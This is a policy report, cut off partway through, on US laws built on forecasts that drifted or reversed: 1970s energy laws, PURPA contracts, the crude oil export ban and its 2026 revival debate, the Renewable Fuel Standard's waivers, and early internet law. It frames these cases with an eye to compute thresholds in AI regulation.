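# Laws built on forecasts that reversed, and what they imply for AI thresholds

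## How a policy comes to rest on a forecast, and how it can be revised

Lawmakers write rules for the conditions they expect. Rationing fuel makes sense if fuel will stay short, and restricting the export of fast computers makes sense if fast computers will stay rare. Sometimes the condition reverses while the law is still in force. In the United States this happened to energy laws of the 1970s that assumed lasting shortage, internet laws written when few people were online, export limits on supercomputers, and plans for a federal budget surplus. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had projected a surplus of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011 if the laws of January 2001 stayed unchanged, but CBO (2011) later estimated a deficit of $6.2 trillion for the period. Rules for artificial intelligence could have the same problem. Several of them attach duties to models trained with more than a stated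 amount of computation, so they depend on an expectation about what that amount will continue to indicate about a model.

### A rule that drifts and then reverses

Suppose a town has 10,000 households and one reservoir, which can supply 200,000 cubic metres of water a month, or 20 per household. Its engineers expect the population to grow while the reservoir stays the same size. So the council passes an ordinance requiring any household whose meter shows more than 20 cubic metres in a month to fit flow restrictors to its taps and pay a surcharge.

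The ordinance rests on a premise, a forecast condition that must hold for a rule to work as intended. Here the premise is that water will stay scarce. The 20 cubic metres are a threshold, a measured level above which a legal duty or restriction begins. The meter reading is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the lawmakers care about. The council cares about waste, but a high reading can come from a family of nine as well as from a hose left running.

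Ten years later the town has 12,500 households and the same reservoir, so each household's share is 16 cubic metres. The threshold is still 20, so a household can take a quarter more than its share with no consequence. Water has become scarcer, as the engineers predicted. This is drift, a change in the expected direction that makes a number out of date but leaves the premise true. The repair is easy to describe, since the council just lowers the threshold from 20 to 16.

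In the twentieth year, a regional pipeline opens and triples the supply to 600,000 cubic metres, or 48 per household. By now the restrictors and two decades of thrift have cut average use to 10 per household, or 125,000 for the whole town. The mains are too wide for so small a flow, so water sits in them for days and goes stale. The utility has to flush 50,000 cubic metres a month out through the hydrants to keep the rest fit to drink. This is a reversal, meaning that the forecast condition has become its opposite.

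Changing the threshold would no longer fix the ordinance. Lowering it from 16 to 12 would leave even more water standing in the pipes. Raising it to 48 would free nearly everybody from the surcharge, but the restrictors would stay on the taps and the hydrants would keep running. The council might instead measure something else, such as how many hours water spends in the mains, reward households for drawing more, or have no rule at all.

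A proxy can also reverse by itself. Suppose the pipeline never comes, water stays scarce, and the heaviest users drill private wells into the ground that feeds the reservoir. Their meters then read close to zero, so a low reading, which used to indicate thrift, now indicates the worst drain on the supply. The ordinance always depended on two premises, that water would be scarce and that low meter readings meant low use, but few councils would write down the second.

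*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) examined British economic policy from 1970 to 1989 and distinguished changes to the setting of a policy instrument, to the instrument itself, and to the goals behind it. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting the level of benefit. British governments often changed settings such as the minimum lending rate. They changed instruments less often, as when they introduced a new system of monetary control in 1971. They rarely changed goals. Hall's example is the move from Keynesian to monetarist economics.

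When a forecast drifts, officials need only change a setting, but when it reverses, they need at least a new instrument and may have to change the goal too, as when a town that wanted to save water finds that it wants to move it. On Hall's account, the smaller changes do not build up into the larger one, because officials can adjust settings for years without questioning the framework behind them. When rival frameworks compete, experts often cannot agree on what data would settle the matter, so it is settled by politics and authority. Hall's evidence comes from one country and one field of policy, but the point applies to others. A water office that has lowered its threshold slightly every January for fifteen years is well prepared to do so again, but poorly prepared to replace the threshold with a different instrument.

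### Listing what a plan assumes

The council could have listed both premises on the day it voted. A method for doing this has existed since around 1990, when James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army. The Army had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends into a most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, thought this was reasonable during the Cold War but risky after it. They proposed starting instead from what planners can know, which is the existing plan and its assumptions.

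An assumption, in their sense, is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. It is important only if the plan would have to change significantly were the assertion false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. This assumption was not important by that test, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so, because its operations would stay much the same if it fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the draft doctrine under study would not work without it, but the doctrine's documents left it unstated. The team found 23 assumptions in the draft, eight of them implicit. Among the examples it published, it judged only the implicit ones to be arguably important.

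Planners then ask which important assumptions are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, would break it within the planning period. The planners define a signpost for each vulnerable assumption. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which shares its title with the RAND report, describes a signpost as an event or threshold showing that the assumption is broken or dangerously weak. The book also renames important assumptions "load-bearing", which is close to what "premise" means here. Finally, the planners choose shaping actions, which are meant to make the assumption hold, or occasionally to make it fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

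The town's ordinance depended on the assumption that water would stay scarce, and that assumption was vulnerable as soon as anyone could imagine a pipeline being built within twenty years. A sensible signpost that it was failing would have been a reservoir more than 90 percent full at the end of three consecutive summers. As a hedge, the ordinance could have included a power to suspend it.

Dewar also explains that this work is best done early because once a plan succeeds, people forget the assumptions that made it work. The assumptions become part of standard procedure and are eventually so widely accepted that nobody can challenge them. Late in 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the company's plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The planner was surprised, then agreed it would be prudent to think through a downturn or two. The market fell before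 the company had finished doing so.

There is little evidence on how well the method works. Its inventors, Dewar and colleagues, concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and they propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. The method is also harder to apply to legislation. Army planners report to commanders who can order a new plan. An agency may see a signpost for a statute but have no power to change the statute, while the legislature that has the power is busy with something else.

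### Hacker's account of drift

Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, has explained how a mismatch can last for decades after everyone concerned has seen it. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) uses "drift" for a change in what a policy does without any significant change in its structure. The standard example, given in *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), is the US federal minimum wage. Congress has not indexed it to inflation, so its real value falls as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. People who want a lower minimum wage therefore only have to block a vote on that law.

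Hacker's longer example is a pensions law of 1974, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. In 1974 most health plans came from insurers who pooled the medical risks of many firms, but employers rushed to finance their own plans to gain the exemption. As the number of uninsured Americans rose, the clause increasingly hindered states that tried to respond. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising one clause, which in the American system is far easier than winning new legislation.

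This sense of "drift" is wider than the one defined above. Hacker's drift covers changes in the direction lawmakers expected and in the opposite one, so it would include both the town's stale mains and its outdated 20 cubic metres. In the narrower sense only the outdated number counts, and the mains are the result of a reversal. Hacker's drift also requires the rule to stay unchanged. Drift in the narrower sense is a change in the rule's surroundings, so it has happened even if the council corrects the number the next morning.

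Whichever definition one prefers, Hacker's attention to people who gain from leaving a rule alone still applies. In the town, these might be the firms that sell flow restrictors. But drift does not require active blocking, as Galvin and Hacker (2020) point out in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. Legislators may lack a large enough coalition or have other priorities.

### The means of revision

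A review mechanism is any provision by which people can check a rule and change it after its making. The main ones are these.

| Mechanism | How it works | In the invented town |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | The ordinance lapses after ten years unless the council votes for it again |
| Periodic review | An official or body must examine the rule at set intervals and report | The water office reports to the council every third year |
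| Trigger | The rule changes automatically when a stated measurement reaches a stated level | The surcharge stops after three summers that end with a nearly full reservoir |
| Waiver | An official may suspend or reduce a duty without changing the law | The mayor lifts the surcharge for one wet year |
| Delegated power | The legislature lets another body rewrite specified parts of the rule | The water office may reset the 20 cubic metres, and nothing else |
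| Case-by-case designation and rebuttal | An authority may bring in a party below the threshold; a party above it may show that it does not belong there | The office names a well owner with a low reading; the family of nine shows that it wastes nothing |
| Repeal by the legislature | Lawmakers remove or replace the rule by an ordinary vote | The council strikes out the ordinance |

Sunset clauses are common in American law. Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that a significant part of the legislation Congress handles expires automatically unless Congress reauthorizes it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause, which is part of a single statute, from a general sunset law, which requires a legislature to review and reauthorize agencies or programmes on a regular schedule.

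The most familiar trigger is an inflation index. If the council had tied its threshold to supply divided by households, the formula would have produced 16 in the tenth year and 48 in the twentieth, without the council having to meet. Such an index handles drift about as well as anything could, but after a reversal its results, though still correct, are no longer useful. A trigger can handle a reversal only if its drafters imagined it and wrote down what should follow.

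Four questions bring out how a particular law would fare:

1. Who is obliged to notice the change?
2. Who may act, and by when?
3. Can the measure and the direction change, or only the number?
4. What happens if nobody acts?

Reviewers may not notice that a forecast has failed, even where the law requires a review. Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, asks reviewers to compare a regulation's actual outcomes with its rationale and objectives. But the OECD found that 21 of the 38 do not assess whether regulations achieve their objectives when they evaluate them after the fact. It also found that governments use sunset clauses more to limit the number of regulations than to check whether the regulations deliver. A reviewer who counts rules or adds up compliance costs could find the town's ordinance cheap, well enforced and widely obeyed in its twentieth year.

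The second question matters because a power without a deadline suits anyone who would rather wait, such as Hacker's employers. The third follows from Hall's distinction. Under the delegated power described in the table, the water office can change only the setting, so it can correct drift but can do very little about a reversal, even if its engineers clearly understand what has happened.

As for the fourth, *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, says that permanent and temporary laws differ only in their default: if legislators do nothing, a permanent law continues and a temporary one stops. Neither default is safe in general. If the ordinance lapses in its tenth year, when the premise still holds, the reservoir loses its protection just as the town needs it most. If it continues in the twentieth, the hydrants run. A sunset clause also makes no practical difference if legislators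 renew out of habit, a weakness that Quandt stresses in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*.

### What four reversals cannot show

This report covers the energy, internet, supercomputer and budget cases because their forecasts reversed, so they cannot show how often forecasts reverse. Estimating that would also require examining laws whose forecasts held.

A subtler danger is drawing conclusions only from cases that share an outcome, as Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* with studies of economic growth. Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among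 the East Asian countries alone, differences in repression were associated with 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the much larger sample of developing countries, the figure was 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. The earlier studies had not looked at slow-growing countries, which repressed labour just as often.

The same mistake would be easy to make with laws. Even if none of the four American cases had a trigger, that wouldn't show the missing trigger was to blame, because laws whose forecasts held may lack one just as often. Geddes allows that a sample chosen this way can be used to explain differences among its own members, and the four cases differ in how lawmakers revised them and how long it took. Comparing them can suggest which provisions helped, but no more than that, because there are only four and they come from different decades and fields.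 Estimating how often premises fail would require a random sample of statutes and a record, made at enactment, of the assumptions behind each one. Such records will be hard to find if Dewar is right about how assumptions get buried.

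## Energy laws written for shortage, from 1975

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans on television that the oil and natural gas that supplied three-quarters of their energy were running out, and that domestic production was falling by about 6 percent a year. At that rate it would have halved by 1988, but American wells produced almost as much crude oil that year as in 1977, and about a tenth less gas. The Central Intelligence Agency published a forecast the same month that world demand for oil from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would reach 47 to 51 million barrels a day by 1985, and that prices would rise sharply.

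Refiners paid about $37 a barrel for imported crude in 1981. High prices led drivers and factories to use less oil and countries outside OPEC to pump more. In 1985 OPEC produced only about 16 million barrels a day, and by 1986 imported crude cost about $14 a barrel.

The gas forecast failed for a different reason. In the mid-1970s pipelines cut deliveries to some customers, which made it look as if the gas fields were running out. Part of the cause was federal price controls, which left little incentive to drill for gas to sell across state lines. On 9 November 1978 Carter signed a law that began to remove this cause by lifting the controls. The same day he signed another that restricted the use of gas, on the expectation that it would stay scarce. Demand then fell, and for much of the 1980s the country had more gas than it could sell.

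### Gas in power stations

The Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act (Fuel Use Act) restricted gas on the premise that gas and oil would be too scarce to burn where coal would do, as in power stations. According to the U.S. Code, one of the act's original purposes was to conserve both fuels for uses that had no alternative. A household gas furnace, for example, cannot run on coal.

The act therefore barred new power stations from using gas or oil as their main fuel and required them to be able to run on coal or another substitute. It put similar limits on large industrial boilers and required existing power stations to stop burning gas by 1990. The Department of Energy could grant exemptions, for instance to a plant that could not obtain coal.

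Congress dropped the 1990 deadline in 1981. In May 1987, with gas cheap and plentiful, it also lifted the ban on new gas-fired stations, leaving mostly paperwork. Under *Public Law 100-42* (1987), the owner of a new station meant to run around the clock files a certificate that the plant could use coal or another alternative fuel. The certificate takes effect on the day of filing. The Secretary of Energy has 15 days to publish a notice of it and 60 days to ask for supporting documents. The law also removed the conservation of gas and oil from the act's list of purposes, so Congress changed the goal as well as the policy instrument, which Hall found to be rare. The rest of the statute stayed on the books. As amended to 2004, the *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978* still had a section on the social and economic effects of increased coal production.

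Repeal took eight and a half years, which is fairly quick for a law with no sunset clause or trigger. It helped that the ban hurt an easily identified group, gas producers, who had fuel they could not sell. The power stations were harder to change than the law. Most of the large ones that utilities completed in the 1980s were coal or nuclear plants, which can operate for forty years or more. The act was only partly responsible for this, because utilities had ordered many of the plants before 1978 and had their own reasons to distrust the gas supply.

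Its defenders could also point out that power companies built many gas-fired plants around 2000, and that in 2005 the average price of gas rose above $8 per million British thermal units, several times its level in the 1990s. A country with only gas-fired plants would have suffered badly. This is a good argument for a mixture of plants, but a weaker one for a prohibition, which applies however few gas-fired plants a country has.

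### A price fixed for ten years

Carter signed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, or PURPA, on the same day as the Fuel Use Act. The California Public Utilities Commission (1998) described it as a reaction to dependence on foreign oil and soaring energy prices. PURPA required utilities to buy electricity from small independent producers, such as wind farms and factories that generate power from waste heat. The price could be up to the utility's "avoided cost", meaning what it would otherwise have spent to generate or buy the same electricity.

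That formula contains no forecast. If cheaper oil lowers a utility's avoided cost, the price it owes a wind farm can fall too. Many of California's first small producers were paid energy prices that followed short-term costs. But a developer who wants a bank loan has to show what the plant will earn years ahead. So on 7 September 1983, according to the California Public Utilities Code, the commission approved a contract based on long-run avoided costs to encourage new producers. The contract, called Interim Standard Offer 4, could run for up to thirty years, and a producer could choose to receive forecast energy prices for the first ten.

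A hypothetical contract shows what that choice involved. Suppose a wood-burning plant sells 100 million kilowatt-hours a year to a utility. When the contract is signed, the utility's avoided cost is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and forecasters expect it to rise by half a cent every year as oil gets more expensive. Under the contract, the utility pays the forecast prices for ten years and its actual avoided cost after that. The forecast is right for two years. In the third year, the price of oil collapses, and avoided cost drops to 3 cents and stays there.

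| Year | Contract price, cents | Actual avoided cost, cents | Extra cost to the utility's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | None |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | None |
| 3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | $4.0 million |
| 6 | 8.5 | 3.0 | $5.5 million |
| 10 | 10.5 | 3.0 | $7.5 million |
| 11 | 3.0 | 3.0 | None |

Over the ten years, customers pay $82.5 million for electricity that the utility could have produced for $36.5 million, so the failed forecast costs them $46 million. The annual loss keeps growing after the collapse because the contract price still rises according to the abandoned forecast. The commission could protect customers from new contracts by withdrawing the offer in the third year, but this contract would remain in force. In the eleventh year, the plant's income drops from $10.5 million to $3 million.

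If avoided cost had risen by a full cent each year, the same contract would have saved customers $22.5 million over the decade compared with the going rate. A fixed price insures customers against expensive fuel, so losing money when fuel stays cheap doesn't by itself make the contract a mistake. But California's terms were unusual because utilities had to accept every eligible producer who signed. When a forecast is too high, developers notice and sign more contracts, just when each one is a bad bargain for customers.

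The California Public Utilities Commission suspended new contracts in April 1985, about nineteen months after approving them, because developers had signed up far more capacity than planned. Developers who had already signed kept their terms. By 1990 the commission was dealing with "negative avoided costs" (California Public Utilities Commission, 1990). On some nights contract power was so plentiful that a utility had to shut down one of its own large plants, which it then could not bring back to full output in time. Buying the contract power therefore cost more than generating the same amount would have. The policy was meant to relieve a shortage of electricity, but during those hours an additional kilowatt-hour had negative value. In 1998 the commission was still deciding whether Southern California Edison owed the forecast price on electricity that a plant produced above its rated capacity.

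New York's legislature used a cruder method in the early 1980s, requiring utilities to pay small producers at least six cents per kilowatt-hour, even where avoided cost was lower. It ended this "six-cent law" for new contracts in 1992 but left existing ones in force. In 1998 one utility, Niagara Mohawk, paid a group of producers more than $3 billion in cash, plus shares, to cancel or rewrite their contracts.

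Utilities had little choice but to pay. In a 1995 New Jersey case, a federal appeals court ruled that PURPA prevented state regulators from reopening the price in a contract they had already approved. Lenders would defend this rule, since nobody would finance a thirty-year plant if regulators could cut the price in the third year, but it also stops regulators from correcting a price that turns out to be wrong. Regulators have more room before the contract is signed, when they can limit the quantity on offer, shorten the period of fixed prices, or tie part of the price to the cost of fuel.

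PURPA brought new companies into a business that utilities had kept to themselves, and the California Public Utilities Commission later credited it with helping the state meet its renewable energy targets. Nearly forty years after the law, the commission was still discussing how to set a fixed avoided cost for a long-term contract.

### The ban on exporting crude oil

Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States in 1973, and in 1975 Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which directed the president to issue a rule prohibiting crude oil exports. The law assumed that the United States would be short of oil. It also assumed that producers would have a reason to sell abroad. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains in *U.S. Crude Oil Export Policy* that federal price controls at the time kept domestic oil below the world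 price. Ending price controls in 1981 removed that reason to export, but the ban continued.

For decades this hardly mattered, because American output fell from 1970 to 2008, as expected, and few companies had oil they wanted to sell overseas. Exports (which the rules allowed in some cases, such as sales to Canada) averaged 287,000 barrels a day in 1980 and only 9,000 in 2002. The ban blocked few sales, so nobody had much reason to examine it.

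Then drillers learned to extract oil profitably from shale by combining horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing. Output rose by nearly 80 percent between January 2010 and April 2015, to 9.7 million barrels a day. In its main 2014 projection, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, had expected output to reach about that level in 2019.

The reversal was only partial. The country still imported millions of barrels a day, and its refineries needed about 15 million. But the new oil was light, many Gulf Coast refineries were equipped for heavy crude from Canada and Latin America, and the new oilfields lacked adequate pipelines. Light oil piled up, and at times American crude sold for $30 a barrel less than comparable oil abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113* (2016).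 The United States was short of oil overall but had too much light crude, and the ban applied to all crude alike.

The ban on crude exports also did not cover petrol and diesel, so refiners could buy cheap domestic crude, refine it, and sell the products abroad at world prices. Exports of oil products and related liquids rose from about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2007 to 4.1 million in August 2014. The ban did little for motorists, because pump prices followed the world market. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the available studies in *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014). The studies suggested that ending the ban would raise the price of American crude by $2 to $8 a barrel but lower consumer fuel prices by 2 to 12 cents a gallon.

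The law already had a waiver. The president could exempt exports that served the national interest, and the Commerce Department could approve others case by case. But the tests were strict. A company that wanted to swap crude with a country other than Canada or Mexico had to show, among other things, that it could not reasonably sell the oil at home, and by the end of 2014 the department had never approved such a swap. Companies instead looked for ways around the definition of crude. Oil no longer counted as "crude" once it had gone through a distillation tower, but it was unclear how little processing would be enough.

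Congress repealed the ban in December 2015 after nearly two years of debate. A U.S. House of Representatives report on an earlier repeal bill gave the bill's purpose as "to adapt to changing crude oil market conditions". Legislators rarely state so plainly that a premise has failed. Congress still had to buy off some opponents. Independent refiners had profited from cheap crude, much as the employers Hacker describes profited from their exemption in the pensions law, and they received a more generous tax deduction for transport costs. Owners of American-flagged ships had wanted a guaranteed share of the cargo but instead got higher subsidies, up from $3.1 million to about $5 million a year for each ship in a defence reserve programme. President Obama's side obtained subsidies for renewable energy.

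The ban's supporters made a serious argument that the new plenty might not last. In a memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2015) noted that oil prices had recently plunged and questioned whether output could keep growing. They looked right for a few months. In the two months after repeal, exporters sent only three cargoes to destinations that the ban had closed, about 27,000 barrels a day, because American and foreign crude now cost almost the same. Studies during the debate had put likely exports between zero and 2 million barrels a day. By 2019, exports were almost 3 million barrels a day, according to GAO's *Crude Oil Markets* (2020).

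### What the war with Iran did to the repeal

Congress had made provision in case shortage returned. The statute generally bars federal officials from restricting crude exports, but it lets the president restrict them for up to a year on any of three grounds. The clause appears under the heading *Oil Exports, Safety Valve, and Maritime Security* in PolicyRisk's 2026 copy of the statute.

The president may restrict oil exports by declaring a national emergency, and may renew the restriction a year at a time. The president may also restrict exports as part of sanctions. The third ground is a finding by the Secretary of Commerce that exports have caused lasting shortages or prices well above world levels, and that these have cost American jobs or are likely to. The finding would be hard to make, because the secretary would have to attribute the damage directly to exports. But the president hardly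 needs it, because declaring an emergency is enough, and the emergency does not have to concern oil.

In 2026 the war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. American crude rose from $67 a barrel before the war to more than $101 on 19 March. Axios' *Iran war reignites debate over U.S. oil exports* (2026) reported that officials had floated a renewed ban on oil exports inside the White House the week before. By 19 March the administration was telling oil executives that it had ruled out a ban, according to Cai and Lefebvre's *Trump officials rule out oil export ban in meeting with industry execs* (2026). In May President Trump said of export curbs, "We don't need them." By then the United States had passed Saudi Arabia as the largest exporter of crude, Bloomberg's *Trump Rejects Need for Curbs on Oil Exports After Trade Surge* (2026) reported,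 though experts were warning that the country's reserve of supply was running low.

Calls for an export ban continued. In June Representative Brad Sherman of California drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have banned exports of crude, petrol and diesel until the president declared the fighting over and certified that the strait was fully open. Unlike the 1975 ban, it specified when it would end. It also included a waiver for crude that American refineries could not process efficiently. In September Trump supported a ban on diesel exports, according to Walker's *Trump backs ban on diesel exports* (2026). Ten days later, after European countries agreed to release diesel from their reserves, he said that a ban "was never really on the table", according to CNA's *Trump rules out diesel export ban after European release* (2026).

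The power to restrict exports that Congress kept in 2015 covers only crude oil, not the fuels motorists buy, so a ban on diesel exports would have needed a different law. *Why restricting US oil exports would backfire*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, suggests that the president's general emergency powers over trade could be used to restrict exports of refined products. Crude was also the smaller export in 2025, at about 4 million barrels a day compared with about 7 million of refined products and gas liquids.

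The premise of 1975 became true again in March 2026 if it was that oil would be scarce and expensive, but it stayed false if it was that the United States could not produce enough oil to have any to spare, since exports were at a record. The second version seems more useful, because the effect of an export ban depends on what would happen to the oil kept in the country. Ben Cahill, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told Axios that American refineries were already processing as much domestic crude as they could. Glenn Schwartz of Rapidan Energy, a consultancy, expected a ban to lower prices only slightly and briefly, until drillers and refiners cut back.

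Supporters of restrictions can reply that a small, temporary reduction is worth having in an emergency, and that a country's own fuel should go to its own people first. The power may also have some value even if no president uses it. Representative Jodey Arrington of Texas takes the opposite view. His bill, described in *Arrington Introduces Legislation to Safeguard the Future of American Energy Exports*, would let future presidents ban crude exports only after proving a credible risk to national security. He is concerned about investment because a company deciding whether to build an export terminal has to allow for the chance that a president will close it.

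### Fuel that nobody could make

By 2007 shortage was again the normal forecast. Imports supplied about 60 percent of the oil Americans used, and Congress responded by greatly expanding the Renewable Fuel Standard, a 2005 rule that requires refiners and importers to blend plant-based fuel into what they sell. The new law set yearly volumes that rose from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022. From 2015, no more than 15 billion gallons of each year's total could come from conventional biofuel, mainly ethanol made from corn starch. Most of the later growth was to come from cellulosic fuel, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, such as stalks and wood, and which almost nobody was producing commercially in 2007.

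Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compares the table with what producers can supply, and it has always had to lower the cellulosic figure. The Congressional Research Service lists both sets of numbers in *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026).

| Year | Cellulosic fuel in the statute, million gallons | EPA's final requirement, million gallons | Final as share of statute |
|---|---|---|---|
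| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.08% |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 1.9% |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 4.1% |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 3.9% |

The final figures are a fair guide to output because the EPA issued those for 2014 and 2021 after the years were over, when it could count what producers had made. Even these small amounts overstate the original plan's success, because most of the growth since 2014 has come from gas captured at landfills and farms, which the EPA counts as cellulosic, and very little from the liquid fuel that Congress intended.

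The condition behind the whole programme, the country's growing dependence on foreign oil, reversed. Since 2020 the United States has exported more petroleum than it has imported. The cellulosic forecast did not strictly reverse, because the fuel was scarce in 2007 and stayed scarce. Demand for petrol also stopped growing, which caused a problem the drafters had not planned for. Most American petrol contains at most 10 percent ethanol, because more can damage older engines and pumps. If drivers buy 140 billion gallons in a year, refiners can blend in about 14 billion gallons of ethanol, less than the 15 billion in the table. The industry calls this limit the blend wall.

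### The waivers, step by step

The law contained more means of revision than the other three put together. For cellulosic fuel, the procedure is as follows.

1. The EIA sends the EPA an estimate of how much cellulosic fuel producers will make in the coming year.
2. If the projected output is below the figure in the statute, the EPA must reduce the requirement to the projected amount. It has until 30 November of the year before.
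3. The EPA may then take up to the same amount off two broader requirements, one for all advanced biofuel and one for all renewable fuel.
4. It must also offer refiners credits, at a price set by a formula, which they can buy in place of the missing fuel.

A separate general waiver covers cases where the requirement would severely harm the economy or the environment, or where domestic supply is inadequate. It lasts one year unless the EPA renews it. A third waiver, for sudden rises in the price of biodiesel and similar fuels, had not been used when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the waivers in *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022).

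The EPA used the first two for 2016. The statute required 4.25 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel, but the EPA expected only 0.23 billion, so it had to cut that requirement by 4.02 billion. It could cut the broader requirements by up to the same amount and chose to cut them by 3.64 billion, which lowered the total for all renewable fuel from 22.25 billion gallons to 18.61 billion. The EPA thought that was still too much for the blend wall, so it used the general waiver to cut another half a billion.

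In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the extra cut. The EPA had argued that supply was inadequate because petrol stations and drivers could not use so much ethanol, but the court held that "inadequate supply" did not include weak demand. The EPA eventually restored the 500 million gallons in two parts, in 2022 and 2023. Congress had written the waiver for producers who could not make enough fuel, but much of the difficulty with ethanol came from drivers who did not need it.

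The cellulosic waiver has a different weakness, which critics in the biofuel industry have stressed. The mandate was supposed to create a market certain enough that investors would build factories. If the EPA lowers the requirement to whatever the factories are going to produce, nobody pays much when the factories aren't built, and investors lose that certainty. Refiners answer that they should not have to pay for the failure of an industry they do not control. The courts have tended to agree with the refiners. In 2013 judges struck down the 2012 cellulosic requirement because the EPA had let its wish to promote the fuel influence its estimate of production. It is hard to see how any waiver could satisfy both sides, since the biofuel industry wants the requirement to increase production and refiners want it to match actual production.

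### The reset rule

Annual waivers do not change the table, so Congress added a provision to correct it. If the EPA waives at least 20 percent of a requirement for two years running, or at least 50 percent in a single year, it must rewrite the volumes for the remaining years in the table. This reset could change volumes only from 2016 onwards. The EPA must work out the new volumes with the Departments of Energy and Agriculture, considering factors such as expected production, energy security, food prices and the environment.

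The reset is cleverly drafted, and people writing AI thresholds might want to copy it. It uses the size of the waivers to measure how badly the forecast has failed, so nobody has to prove the failure separately. It also replaces a forecast from 2007 with one made by people who know what has happened since.

The reset provision took twelve years to have any effect. The 2010 waiver cut the cellulosic volume by more than 90 percent, which met the condition for a reset at once. Cuts of 29 and 48 percent in 2014 and 2015 met it for advanced biofuel. For all renewable fuel, the 2017 cut of 19.7 percent fell just short, but larger cuts in 2018 and 2019 met the condition. The statute gives the EPA one year from such a waiver to issue new volumes. In July 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2017), the agency reported only that it would begin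 technical analysis for a future reset. It first used the power in the summer of 2022, to set volumes for 2020 to 2022. By then 2020 and 2021 were over, and the statute's table of volumes ended with 2022.

The reset had a measure, a duty and a deadline, but when the EPA missed the deadline, the old table stayed in force and the agency kept waiving most of it every autumn, or later. It issued the requirements for 2014 in November 2015, two years late. The ease of the annual waiver probably made the delay tolerable, because refiners who could count on relief each year had less reason to sue for a permanent correction. A default in the statute would have changed this, for example by setting each later volume at the previous year's actual output until the EPA produced a new table.

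The programme's defenders can reasonably argue that this matters less than it seems. Corn ethanol production has broadly kept up with its part of the table, reaching about 16.5 billion gallons in 2025, none of which has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The Congressional Research Service also credits the waivers with letting the EPA set requirements that refiners could meet. On this view, the cellulosic targets were aspirational, and the waivers let the rest of the law work even though those targets were missed.

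Since 2023 the law has had no table of volumes, so the EPA sets them itself, using the same factors as in a reset. It must by law choose a cellulosic figure that it does not expect to have to waive. In 2023 it chose 1.09 billion gallons for 2024 and 1.38 billion for 2025. Producers fell short in both years, and the agency cut the figures to 1.01 billion and 1.21 billion, the second in *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026). The RNG Coalition (2025), which represents producers of gas from landfills and farms, petitioned against the first cut, arguing that a waiver after the fact undermines the programme. But the EPA's errors were about 7 and 12 percent on forecasts made one and two years ahead, while the forecast Congress wrote into law in 2007 was wrong by 96 percent in its final year.

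## Internet laws written for a small and costly network, 1986 to 1998

Congress wrote the main American internet laws between 1986 and 1998, when few people were online and storing data was expensive. Their premises are harder to check than an energy forecast, which anyone can compare with later prices and output. In one case, people still disagree about what the premise was.

The laws also differ in how they can change. A rule about old email had no review mechanism, so a court eventually corrected it. The law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts has no expiry date, though some members of Congress want to add one. The copyright law of 1998 requires a review of one provision every three years but none of another. A ban on internet taxes had an expiry date, which Congress kept postponing.

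### Old email

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 governs how officials obtain messages from the companies that store them. For an unopened email up to 180 days old, investigators needed a search warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause. For anything older, they could use a subpoena, which may not need a judge's approval, or a court order with a lower standard of proof, as long as they eventually told the customer.

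In 1986, Congress treated email older than 180 days as abandoned. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on a bill to change that rule, attributes it to limited storage, since people could not keep many messages on their computers. A 10-megabyte hard disk for a home computer cost about $700 at the time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) noted that service companies often kept copies of messages for about three months as a safeguard for their systems. A message still there after six months had lasted twice as long as usual, so its age was a reasonable sign that its owner had no interest in it.

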